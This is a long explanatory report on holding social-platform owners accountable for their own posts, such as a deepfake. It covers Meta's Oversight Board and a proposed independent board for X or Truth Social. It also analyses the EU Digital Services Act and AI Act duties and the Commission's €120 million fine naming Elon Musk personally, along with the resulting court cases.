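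If he kept the post up, the likely penalty would be a "High Risk AI" label. The Board has less experience with penalties on accounts. It ruled on Facebook's suspension of Trump in 2021, after Facebook referred the case, but only recently reviewed how Meta permanently disables accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported in June that the Board had found "serious questions" about due process. That review protects users from the company. Users cannot ask the Board to suspend someone else's account, though the Board's questions can prompt Meta to do it, as they did with the Haifa page. Meta's staff are unlikely to do the same when the questions are about their chief executive.

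Zuckerberg could also retaliate without breaking any promise. He could refuse to add money to the trust after 2028, send the Board fewer cases, or rewrite the manipulated media rule before the next complaint, though he could not fire the members or take back money already in the trust. If he rewrote the rule, the Board could still judge Meta against human rights standards, but the case against him would be weaker.

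### Whether the Board limits Meta's power

The harshest criticism of the Board is that it makes Meta's decisions look more legitimate without taking any power away from the company. The law review article *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* calls it a "made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator". Its decisions "technically bind no one", because Meta set it up voluntarily and no state gave it authority. On this view, the Board's resemblance to a court leads users to trust the outcome more, while Meta remains free to ignore the most burdensome parts. Meta's conduct in January 2025 fits this criticism well, because it kept obeying rulings on single posts while it replaced much of the moderation system behind them.

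Carozza answers that Meta supports "an independent level of public scrutiny that other companies have not yet embraced". The Board also argues that its work makes Meta explain decisions it used to keep secret. There is good evidence for this. The Board's decisions contain the only detailed public description of Meta's three manipulated media labels. In October 2026, months after Meta renewed the Board's funding, the Board's co-chairs publicly criticized the company for mistakes that affected a protest group's Instagram account in the United States and President Lula's advertising accounts in Brazil.

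Meta's Oversight Board has real influence over how the company treats ordinary users, and its members seem willing to criticize the company that funds them. But a reputation for independence will not bind an owner who is willing to accept bad publicity, as Musk and Trump often have been.

Two of the Board's members, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, wrote in Tech Policy Press that an independent overseer's needs include secure funding, standards from outside the company and published reasons for its decisions. These are good conditions for any board, but one that had to rule against the owner would need a few more.

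### What a board at X or Truth Social would need

First, the board should be able to open cases itself. Meta's Board mostly waits for users to appeal, which works because Meta has billions of users, many of whom dislike any given post. Truth Social's users are mostly Trump's supporters, so there might be few complaints about his posts. At X, a critic of Musk's post would have nothing to appeal. The board should also be able to finish a case after the owner deletes the post. It could keep a copy and publish its finding without restoring the original.

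The board would also need to see how the platform ranks posts. For the Harris video, it would ask X how many of the roughly 130 million views came from recommendations to people who did not follow Musk, and whether any setting or list treated his account differently. Only X has those records. The board's own engineers should be able to query them directly, without advance notice, because Musk can fire the X staff who would otherwise summarize them for the board.

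Funding is the easiest problem to fix. Meta's Board had to negotiate for its future because it depends on payments every few years. An owner could instead give the trust a single large endowment. If the trust spent 4 percent of it each year, the endowment would have to be $750 million to provide the $30 million a year that Meta promised in 2024. A smaller board that heard only cases about the owner and other senior figures could operate on much less. Unlike the trust that holds Trump's shares, the board's trust would have to be irrevocable.

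The hardest part is giving the board authority over the owner's account. The board would need the power to label his posts, limit their reach and, after repeated violations, suspend him. If it had to ask the company's staff to do this, they would face the same pressure as any X moderator who considers labeling one of Musk's posts. A tool that lets the board apply penalties directly would be better. The board should also be able to add a temporary label within hours, while it considers the case, because a ruling that comes after the feed has stopped recommending a post achieves very little.

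A board that could suspend the owner could abuse that power, and Musk would reasonably worry that his political opponents would take control of it. Limiting the board to the rules the company had published when the owner posted would reduce these risks, and would also stop him from rewriting the rules to win a pending case. The board would have to publish its reasons, and he could have a right of appeal to an outside arbitrator. Users in the EU can already take some disputes to bodies that the platforms do not control.

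Even a board with all these powers would need the owner's agreement at the start, and he could later order engineers to switch off its tools. To prevent this, the company could sign a contract with the trust that lets the trustees sue if the company ignores a ruling. A court could then enforce the promise even though no law required the company to make it. Musk and Trump have little reason to sign such a contract voluntarily. A regulator might be able to demand one as a condition of settling a case, and an owner who later dismantled the board would then risk reopening the case.

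## What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the regulator best placed to demand concessions from X. It enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and can investigate X without Musk's permission, and he cannot dismiss its officials or cut their budget. But the DSA puts its duties on the provider, the company legally responsible for a service, and none of the articles that could apply to an owner's post mentions owners.

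The strictest duties apply only to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. X is one of them. Truth Social has far too few European users to qualify, so a post by Trump there would fall under the act's lighter rules, enforced by a national regulator. Article 19 exempts micro and small companies from several of those rules, including those on complaints and recommender systems.

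### A lawful deepfake, a week before a vote

Suppose the owner of a very large platform posts a deepfake of a candidate a week before a national election in an EU country. In it, she appears to promise, in a cloned voice, to halve state pensions. He adds no label, although the company's terms forbid users from sharing manipulated media as authentic.

Assume also that the video is lawful in that country, which it would not be everywhere. France, for example, made it a crime in 2024 to publish a deepfake of someone without their consent unless the fake is obvious or disclosed. The DSA itself does not ban deepfakes. It leaves other EU and national laws to define illegal content, and many political fakes will break none of them.

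The table shows how broadly each relevant article could apply, based on the final text that the Council of the European Union published. All of them apply to the owner's account as they do to any other.

| Article | What it can reach | Does it cover a lawful deepfake? | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16: notices | A single post | No | Anyone who reports the post |
| 14(4): fair enforcement of terms | A single post, though a pattern is easier to prove | Yes, if the terms restrict it | The company |
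| 20 and 21: complaints and dispute bodies | A single post | Yes, if the terms restrict it | The person who reported the post |
| 27: recommender transparency | Only the system | It does not depend on content | The company |
| 34 and 35: risk assessment and reduction | Patterns and the system | Yes | The company |
| 37: audits | Patterns and the system | Yes | An auditor the company hires |
| 40: data access | Data on posts, patterns and the system | Yes | Regulators and researchers |

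### Notices and the platform's own terms

Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform about a post they consider illegal. The company must decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, and tell the person its decision. This is the most direct way to challenge a single post, but the company can reject a notice about the pensions video by answering that the video is lawful.

If the video were illegal, the owner's position might matter. Platforms are normally not liable for illegal posts they do not know about, but Article 6(2) removes that protection when the person posting acts "under the authority or the control of the provider". This clearly covers an employee who posts on company orders. The owner is a harder case because he controls the provider, although a chief executive posting about company business might be covered.

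Article 14(4) is more useful because it covers the company's own rules, including rules against lawful content. Companies must apply and enforce their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to everyone's rights. Recital 47, part of the act's preamble, adds that they should not discriminate when they design, apply or enforce the rules. It is hard to call enforcement objective if staff label an ordinary user's copy of the pensions video but not the owner's.

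The owner's lawyers would argue that Article 14(4) protects users from unfair restrictions and does not oblige the company to restrict anyone. The word "enforcing" supports a broader reading that includes such a duty, but the question is unsettled. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that Article 14 could, in principle, bring fundamental rights into disputes between platforms and users, if regulators and courts tie it to established human rights standards. Those rights would protect the candidate and voters, but also the owner's freedom of expression.

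Selective enforcement is also difficult to see from outside. When a platform restricts a post, it must give the user its reasons and send them to a public database that the Commission runs. A decision not to restrict a post creates no entry. A researcher could therefore count the ordinary users whose synthetic media X restricted, but not the times it chose not to restrict the owner's.

The company can also rewrite its terms, as X did in 2025, and Article 14(2) requires it only to inform users of significant changes. It could even openly exempt the owner. The best argument against such an exemption would be that Recital 47 mentions designing the rules, but recitals only help interpret the act and do not create duties.

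### Complaints about doing nothing

In the EU, the candidate would have stronger appeal rights than X's own process gave Harris. Article 20 covers decisions on "whether or not" to remove a post or restrict its visibility, and recital 58 extends the right to complain to people who reported a breach of the platform's terms and found its response inadequate. She would have at least six months to complain. The platform must have qualified staff supervise the decision and cannot leave it to software alone, but those staff work for the owner.

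She could also go to an outside dispute body of her choice under Article 21. A national regulator certifies these bodies, which must be financially independent of the platforms. She would pay little or nothing, and if she won, the platform would cover the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. A non-profit group could bring the complaint for her.

However, the dispute body's decision is not binding, and the body normally has 90 days to reach it, but the election in this example is a week away. Platforms must report how often they carry out such decisions, but a platform that carried out every decision except the one in its owner's case would still report a high rate.

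### The ranking system

Article 27 of the *Digital Services Act* requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If X secretly multiplied the scores of Musk's posts, as reporters alleged in February 2023, it would arguably breach this article, whatever the posts contained. X could reply that a rule about one account is not a main parameter of a system that ranks posts from millions of accounts, but that reply would be weak if the rule put his posts in most users' feeds.

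Article 27 requires disclosure but does not forbid favoritism, so an owner who disclosed that the platform boosts their posts would comply. Article 38 helps users a little more by requiring very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. But that version does not have to be a chronological feed, and it could still boost the owner's posts equally for everyone, since that requires no profiling.

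### Risk assessment and the marking of deepfakes

Articles 34 and 35 are the strongest part of the act for this example. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, a very large platform must assess its systemic risks, the broad harms that could come from its design or use. These risks include negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The company must examine how its recommender system, moderation and enforcement of its terms affect each risk, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce it.

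Lawful posts can count toward systemic risk. One video is probably not a systemic risk on its own, even with tens of millions of views, but it could reveal one if the company's labels, staff and ranking system all fail when the owner is the poster. Article 34 also requires companies to analyze "intentional manipulation of their service", and the wording is not limited to outsiders. A candid assessment at X would therefore consider whether Musk might use the platform to mislead voters. X's employees would have to write that assessment, and most would be reluctant to name their employer as a risk.

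Article 35 suggests eleven kinds of measure, and point (k) covers deepfakes. Under point (k), the platform would prominently mark generated or manipulated media that resembles real people or events and "falsely appears to a person to be authentic or truthful", and would give users an easy way to flag it. The media does not have to be harmful. Point (k) has no exception for satire, although an obvious joke may not appear authentic to anyone.

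The list of measures begins with "may include", so a company need not mark deepfakes if it can reduce the risk effectively in another way. The Commission could not use point (k) alone to order a label on the pensions video. But it could find that a company had failed to reduce a known risk to elections if it had no working way to mark deepfakes or did not apply it to the owner's posts. The Commission has also issued guidelines on elections, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

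### Audits and data

Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor cannot take a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and the auditor then issues an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unlike outsiders, auditors could compare how moderators handled the owner's posts with how they handled similar posts by other people. But the company chooses its auditor, and a negative opinion carries no penalty of its own. The company has a month to adopt the recommended changes or explain why it will not.

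Under Article 41, the company must also have an independent head of compliance who reports directly to its management body. The company cannot remove this person without the management body's approval. This rule protects the head of compliance from managers such as a head of product, but it offers little protection when the owner controls the management body.

Article 40 lets regulators demand the data they need to check compliance and require the company to explain how it designed and tested its recommendation system. They could ask how many views of the owner's posts came from recommendations to people who do not follow him.

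Academic researchers can apply for non-public data through the regulator in the country where the platform is established, which for X is Ireland. They must be independent of commercial interests and must be studying systemic risks in the EU. The platform has 15 days to object, and it can object only if it lacks the data or if access would endanger security or confidential information. A broader group of researchers, including some at non-profit organizations, has a right to data that is public on the platform. X's fine in December 2025 was partly for obstructing that access.

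### From a question to a fine

The Commission can enforce any of these duties without a complaint. It usually starts with a request for information, which it can send before opening a case. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1 percent of its annual turnover. The Commission can also inspect offices, question staff about algorithms and order the company to keep documents. Such an order could be important in a case about an owner, who might stop boosting posts as soon as a reporter noticed.

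The Commission can then open formal proceedings, taking the case over from national regulators. If it thinks the company has broken the rules, it sends the company preliminary findings that set out the problems and possible remedies. The company can see the non-confidential evidence and has at least 14 days to reply. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, also gives its opinion.

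The company can avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding. These could include an outside board with power over the owner's account. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make its reporting and complaint systems easier to use, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out.

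Otherwise the Commission can issue a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is at most €600 million. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day in this example:

€10 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €1.37 million

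A company that breaches the special duties of very large platforms must also submit a plan to fix the breach. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that the Commission had approved X's plan in July. If every other power has failed and the breach is causing serious harm, the Commission can ask the national regulator to seek restrictions on access to the service.

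These procedures are far too slow for a video posted a week before an election, and the act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. Only an interim measure might be quick enough. The Commission can order one when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the company has broken the rules. For example, it might order X to stop recommending unmarked deepfakes of candidates until after the vote. It would need a case that could lead to a non-compliance decision, and it already has one against X's recommender. However, it would have to show that misleading voters seriously damages the platform's users, and it would be intervening in an election campaign, which X's owner would call censorship.

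### What a risk-based case needs

Two sets of preliminary findings from late 2026 show how much evidence the Commission gathers before accusing a company of mishandling a risk.

On 6 November, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the danger of "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed keeps serving similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). In February, it had made separate preliminary findings on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

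Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported that the investigators deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's own rules. They spent two and a half years building their tools and analyzed about 20,000 videos with advice from mental health specialists and system designers. They also obtained internal documents. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, which made it harder for the company to call them unforeseeable. One official said the team had enough information without the exact algorithm.

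The Commission wants TikTok to change its feed, for example by no longer using viewing time as a signal, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release. The Commission did not ask TikTok to remove any videos. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported.

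The second case is more closely related to deepfakes. On 3 December, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some of the ads used AI-generated or manipulated media to suggest that public figures had profited from an investment. The Commission thinks Meta did not study this tactic properly. It also said the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

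In both cases the Commission relied on a pattern and what the company already knew. A similar case about an owner would need many posts, evidence of how the feed spread them, and signs that the company had seen the problem and done too little. The count of Trump's synthetic posts would be a good start if Truth Social were large enough. Musk has fewer documented deepfakes, so a case against X would probably have to include other kinds of misleading posts. The Commission would not have to prove that any of them changed a vote, because Article 34 covers "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones. But it would still have to explain how the posts endangered an election, which is harder than explaining how scam advertisements cost people money.

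### The open investigations into X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 over the spread of illegal content, paid checkmarks, advertising transparency and access to data. The proceedings also covered X's measures against information manipulation, including whether Community Notes works in the EU. The fine in December 2025 dealt only with the transparency issues. Jahangir (2025), in *Brussels Fines Musk's X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*, reported that other investigations stayed open, including one into how X's content and the algorithms that promote it had changed since Musk bought the company.

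In January 2025, about five weeks before a German election in which Musk was openly backing the far-right party AfD, the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve records of future changes for the rest of the year. If X adjusted the feed in Musk's favor during those five weeks, the Commission may have records showing it.

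A year later the Commission widened the case, as described in its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is now examining whether X assessed and reduced all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including the effect of switching to one based on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok on the same day.

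That extension appears to be the latest public step on the recommender, and the Commission does not seem to have issued preliminary findings on the recommender or on disinformation by early December 2026. The case is three years old, slightly older than the Meta case was when it reached preliminary findings. X replaced its ranking system during the investigation, so officials may have had to restart parts of their analysis, and the delay does not necessarily mean that the Commission has lost interest. Jahangir found that by December 2025 the Commission had reached preliminary findings in only six of the 14 formal proceedings it had opened under the act.

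### The AI Act's disclosure duty

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of artificial intelligence, requires people who make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Article 50(4) places this duty on the "deployer", meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Under the EU's 2024 timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Evidently satirical or artistic work needs only a discreet disclosure that does not spoil the work. Companies that supply AI tools must also mark the tools' output in a machine-readable way, although the EU has moved to give tools already on the market more time.

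The owner's duty depends on how he got the video. If he generated the pensions video himself, he might be a deployer, but the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Musk could argue that his political posts are personal. That argument would be weak because he promotes his companies from the same account, but the definition's wording does not settle the question. If his employees made the video for the company, the company would have to disclose that it was synthetic.

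If Musk only shared a video that someone else had made, he would probably have no duty under the AI Act, because reposting a finished file is not using an AI system. The Act would not have required him to restore the parody label he left off the Harris video.

National authorities enforce the AI Act's labeling duty, with fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. A missing label does not make a video illegal content under the DSA. According to recital 136 of the AI Act, platforms should judge whether a post is legal separately from whether it carries the required label.

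### Objections

A common objection is that the Commission has too many roles, since it writes the guidance, investigates companies, decides whether they broke the law and sets the fine. The risks it polices are also vague. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) describes the values at stake as "vaguely-defined and contestable". A company cannot easily know in advance how much protection of "civic discourse" is enough.

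The Commission both investigates companies and punishes them, much as European competition authorities have long done. It must hear the company before it decides, and can base its decision only on objections the company has had a chance to answer. It must also take "utmost account" of the national regulators' views. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. These are good protections, but a company may wait years for a court ruling.

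A stronger criticism is that the Commission does not publish the legal records behind its DSA investigations, as Fabbri (2026) explained in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. Its decision against X became public only because a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives released it. Some secrecy is necessary, since platforms could otherwise learn to game the tests, but outsiders need to see the reasoning to judge whether officials are treating Musk like any other owner. The Commission also faces pressure from the US government, which is harder to withstand than Musk's displeasure. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary said the EU would have to change its digital rules to get a deal on steel and aluminum tariffs.

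The other main objection concerns free speech. A company that faces a fine of up to 6 percent of turnover for a poorly defined risk may find it cheapest to remove anything doubtful. Since the risks include harm to elections, it might remove legal political satire.

The act offers some protection against this. Companies must consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, and harm to freedom of expression is one of the risks they must assess. Users can contest a removal. Point (k) proposes marking deepfakes, which leaves the video up, and the TikTok case shows that the Commission can pursue lawful content without asking for its removal. These protections don't eliminate the incentive to be overcautious, especially when nobody outside the company can see how it weighed the risks.

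A platform with a combative owner would also apply that caution unevenly. Staff could satisfy a nervous compliance department by labeling or demoting thousands of ordinary users' posts while leaving the owner's alone. Article 14(4) is the best defense those users have, so the Commission should compare how X treats Musk's posts with how it treats theirs.

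## The EU's case against X and Elon Musk's personal liability

The Commission has finished one of its cases against X, fining the platform's provider €120 million on 5 December 2025. It counted Musk as part of that provider, so he is liable for the fine along with three of his companies. The European Commission's 183-page *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) contains the full reasoning.

None of the three breaches concerned synthetic media or anything Musk posted, so labeling every deepfake on X, including his, would not have changed the fine. The decision matters for platform owners because the Commission applied the DSA to the person who controls the platform as well as to its local company.

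### What the fine was for

The largest part of the fine, €45 million, was for the blue checkmark. From 2009 Twitter gave it to well-known people after confirming who they were. In November 2022, under Musk, the company began selling it for $7.99 a month with much weaker checks, and buyers soon impersonated Donald Trump, LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly. Twitter paused sales after two days and resumed them a month later, this time requiring a phone number. The Commission found that the company had kept the old badge's design on purpose and so deceived users about who was behind an account.

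Another €40 million was for obstructing researchers. The company closed Twitter's free data program for academics in 2023, later turned away researchers who qualified under the DSA, and banned them by contract from collecting public posts themselves. The remaining €35 million was for an advertising archive that was too slow and too hard to search to be of much use.

The breach over researchers' access to data matters most for checking what an owner does. Both studies of Musk's unusual reach in February 2023 relied on Twitter's data service, and without such access outsiders would find it much harder to notice another boost.

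In March 2024, during the investigation, the Commission asked X about the spread of content made with generative AI. Those questions were part of a separate case on systemic risks, which is still open.

### How Musk came to be on the list

When the Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, it addressed the decision to X's Irish company, then called Twitter International, and sent a copy to the parent, X Holdings. It added Musk on 12 July 2024, two weeks before he shared the Harris video. At that stage it treated Musk and every company he controlled as the provider of X, and called them the "Musk Group". The group included SpaceX, the tunnel builder The Boring Company, the brain-implant company Neuralink and xAI.

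The final decision names only Musk and three companies: the Irish company (now X Internet Unlimited Company), X Holdings, and X.AI Holdings, which became X's ultimate parent in March 2025. The Commission did not explain why it had dropped the others. Leaving them out made the decision easier to defend, because a rocket company, for example, has no obvious responsibility for X's checkmarks.

The DSA does not define "provider", so the Commission had to interpret the word. It started from everyday usage, in which a provider is any person, company or economic entity that provides a service. It then argued that the DSA regulates an activity, whatever the legal form of those who carry it out. On this view, a subsidiary that merely follows its parent's instructions cannot ensure compliance, because the parent makes the relevant decisions. The Commission also pointed out that the DSA bases fines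 on turnover, which it defines using a term from EU merger law that covers a whole business group.

It concluded that a provider can be a "single economic unit" made up of several companies "or even a controlling shareholder". The idea comes from competition law, where the Commission can fine a parent company as well as its subsidiary for the subsidiary's part in a cartel. The parent must have had decisive influence over the subsidiary, meaning that the subsidiary did not decide its own conduct in the market. If the parent owns 100 percent of the subsidiary, EU courts presume such influence unless the parent proves otherwise.

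That presumption covers the companies, since X.AI Holdings owned all of X Holdings, which owned all of the Irish company through a chain of subsidiaries. It does not cover Musk, who had minority co-investors, so the Commission needed evidence that he had actual control.

### The evidence of control

Much of the evidence on Musk comes from routine corporate documents. The Irish company told the Commission that "Elon Musk ultimately controls X Holdings Corp." The Commission also cited the company's articles of association, a 2022 US securities filing on the purchase of Twitter, and a 2024 order by a federal court in California that described Musk as chairman, sole director and controlling shareholder. The size of his stake and what the articles say about him are redacted in the published copy.

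The rest comes from Musk's own posts. On 1 November 2022 he announced the paid checkmark with the words "Power to the people! Blue for $8/month". Later that month he announced separate gold and grey checkmarks for companies and governments. In February 2023 he defended ending free data access, complaining that bot operators were abusing it, and suggested a price of about $100 a month. In March 2025 he announced that xAI had bought X.

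These posts are good evidence because two of them concern breaches. In one, Musk announced the badge that the Commission later found deceptive, and in another he defended the change that cut off researchers. The Commission cited no post of his about the advertising archive, so his liability for that €35 million depends entirely on his general control of the company.

The posts about the badge and data access also date from before August 2023, when X's duties under the DSA began. In May 2025 X told the Commission that its Irish company would have "exclusive decision-making authority" over the service in the EU. If true, this would undercut the claim that Musk decides what X does there. The Commission recorded the statement but did not answer it directly when it explained why Musk was part of the provider. The likely answer is that a company Musk controls could withdraw that authority whenever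 he liked.

If Musk is himself part of the provider, his posts could arguably be X's own content, and the DSA would then not protect X from liability for an illegal post that nobody had reported. The Commission did not discuss this consequence of its reasoning, and no court has considered it. A judge might well decide that Musk posts as an ordinary user.

### X's objections

X argued that only the Irish company could be liable, because the Commission's 2023 decision designating X as a very large online platform was addressed to that company alone. It added that the Commission had used the Irish company's accounts to calculate X's annual supervision fee. The Commission replied that it had designated a service rather than a company, and that at the time it had no power to demand information about who else was behind the service. It had sent copies of the decision to X Holdings and X Corp.,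 and said the accounts used to calculate the fee were X Corp.'s.

The second objection was that a provider is whoever actually runs the service, which leaves out shareholders and companies in unrelated businesses. The Commission answered that the rules would fail if they did not bind whoever makes the final decisions. This is its best argument, because an owner could otherwise set up a subsidiary in Dublin that follows orders and keep all the power elsewhere.

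X's third objection relied on *Sumal*, a 2021 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a cartel victim could sue a subsidiary for its parent's breach only if the subsidiary's business had a specific link to the breach. X said the Commission had to show such a link for each company in Musk's group. The Commission answered that *Sumal* dealt with liability moving down from parent to subsidiary, while in this case it moves up to the people in charge, where the courts require no such link. That distinction makes sense, because a parent can give orders to its subsidiary but not the reverse.

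The Commission's legal basis for applying competition law to the DSA at all is less certain. The cases it cited on decisive influence dealt with companies and, in one instance, a foundation. It cited them only by analogy, and none made an individual jointly liable for the design of a website. EU legislators could have written personal liability for controlling shareholders into the act if they had wanted it.

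The Commission sent Musk its preliminary findings, but he did not file a reply or ask to see the evidence. The companies' lawyers had no authority to act for him.

### How the ceiling moves

Each of the three fines has its own ceiling of 6 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so a narrower definition of the provider lowers the ceiling. X wanted the Commission to count only the Irish company's turnover, while the Commission wanted to count that of the whole economic unit Musk controls.

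When the Commission asked X for the turnover of Musk's whole group, X did not supply it, and gave only the figure for X Holdings. The published decision hides that number as well, but the Commission wrote that the three fines together were no more than 6 percent of it. X Holdings' turnover in 2024 must therefore have been at least

€120 million ÷ 0.06 = €2 billion

The Commission kept the total below even this lower ceiling. The amount can therefore stand even if the EU courts decide that Musk's other companies do not count, as long as X Holdings still counts.

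The ceiling would be higher today because SpaceX took over X's parent company in February 2026. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reported that the satellite internet business Starlink brought in nearly 70 percent of SpaceX's revenue. The AI unit therefore accounted for at most about 30 percent, so SpaceX's total revenue was at least about $10 billion.

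| Companies counted | Annual turnover | Ceiling for each breach |
|---|---|---|
| X Holdings, 2024 | At least €2 billion | At least €120 million |
| SpaceX's AI unit, 2025 | $3.2 billion | $192 million |
| All of SpaceX, 2025 | At least about $10 billion | At least about $600 million |

The Commission never listed the companies whose turnover it would add up, so SpaceX's might have been included even before the merger. Now that SpaceX owns X.AI Holdings, its turnover would be difficult to leave out.

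The Commission did not publish a formula for setting the fines below the ceiling. It weighed how serious each breach was, how many people it affected and how long it had lasted (at least 27 months). It counted the novelty of the DSA in X's favor and found no aggravating circumstances. When X complained that none of this was quantified, the Commission answered that judging seriousness is "a qualitative, rather than quantitative, assessment". Courts have accepted that approach in competition cases, but it leaves outsiders unable to work out why the fine for the checkmark was €45 million rather than €20 million or €90 million.

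### Who owns X now

SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026 and ended its first day worth about $2.1 trillion, according to Caproasia. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that Musk would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the listing.

The merger does not release anyone from the 2025 fine, because the Commission named the companies and Musk individually. For any future breach, the Commission could also name SpaceX, the largest of the companies it dropped from its original list. If SpaceX owns all of X.AI Holdings, it would be presumed to exercise decisive influence over that company.

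The Commission would also find it easier to prove Musk's control and calculate the maximum fine. It could rely on SpaceX's own filings, which describe his control, instead of old posts about checkmarks. SpaceX also has to publish audited accounts, so the Commission could learn its turnover even if X declined to answer.

Outside investors would now also bear part of a fine. The pension officials who objected to SpaceX's share structure estimated that Musk would own about 42 percent of its equity. If SpaceX paid a $192 million fine, his share of the loss would be about $81 million, and outside investors would bear the other $111 million with no power to stop the conduct that caused it. Personal liability could correct this, since the Commission can demand the full fine from any party it named, including Musk. But the Commission has no reason to pursue him as long as a company pays.

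### The response

Musk replied "Bullshit" to the Commission's post announcing the fine, and the next day called for the EU to be abolished. X then closed the Commission's advertising account. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the Commission had exploited a flaw in X's advertising tool to make its announcement look like a video. The Commission had stopped advertising on X in 2023, so the closure had little effect on it. But a public body that relied on X to reach citizens would risk more by penalizing the platform's owner.

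Secretary of State Marco Rubio immediately called the fine an attack on American technology companies and the American people. Later that month, the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had counted Musk's false election posts in 2024.

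The House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority published the decision to support its case that the EU censors Americans. The Commission had marked the text for distribution "only on a 'Need to know' basis". Publication also revealed what the Commission had and had not punished. The Commission ordered X to stop calling users verified without a reliable check, but did not order it to remove any post. The order came closest to regulating speech when it asked X to end the "misleading algorithmic amplification" of accounts with the checkmark. X could comply by labeling the badge honestly or by ending the boost.

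### The court cases

X and Musk filed cases at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. X's Irish company and X Holdings are suing together in case T-114/26, while X.AI Holdings and Musk have separate cases, T-120/26 and T-121/26. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* gives the first case as T-113/26, but The Record counted four listings, so there may be a separate filing under that number.

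X argues that the Commission denied it due process and showed signs of prosecutorial bias, according to ADF International (2026), a Christian legal advocacy group supporting X's case. Azernews' *Musk appeals to court to overturn EU's €120M fine* (2026) reported that Musk wants the court to annul the decision and award him costs.

EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the notice of X.AI Holdings' case, gives the clearest public account of the legal arguments. The company makes eight claims, and the first three dispute the Commission's definition of the provider. X.AI Holdings says that it never received a designation decision, that the DSA's wording and history do not support such a broad definition, and that the single-unit doctrine does not apply in DSA cases unless legislators provide for it. It adds that the Commission can disregard the separation between companies only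 if the corporate form was misused, and that the Commission found no misuse.

Two of X.AI Holdings' other claims look stronger because they depend on dates. The Commission sent its preliminary findings to the Irish company, X Holdings and Musk in July 2024, eight months before X.AI Holdings became X's parent. X.AI Holdings can therefore argue that it never had a chance to answer formal accusations against it. It also says the Commission fined it for a period before it existed. The Commission could answer that X.AI Holdings took over a group that already knew about the case and had replied to it.

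Musk would gain little if X.AI Holdings won on those grounds. The Commission sent him the accusations in 2024, and he had controlled the platform since October 2022, before the DSA's duties began. He could escape personal liability only by persuading the court that a controlling shareholder cannot be part of a provider, or that the Commission failed to prove his control. The second argument looks hard to win because X has admitted that he ultimately controls the company.

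If the court rules that the DSA covers only companies, Musk could not be held personally liable under it in any future case, including the open one on X's recommender system. If the court instead accepts the Commission's reading, every owner who controls a platform will have to assume that the Commission can fine them personally.

### The US government joins the case

On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to intervene on the side of X and Musk. To take part, it needs the court's permission and must show an interest in the result. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), X's case is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach the General Court. The application covers Musk's own case and the one brought by X's Irish company and X Holdings, but not the one brought by X.AI Holdings.

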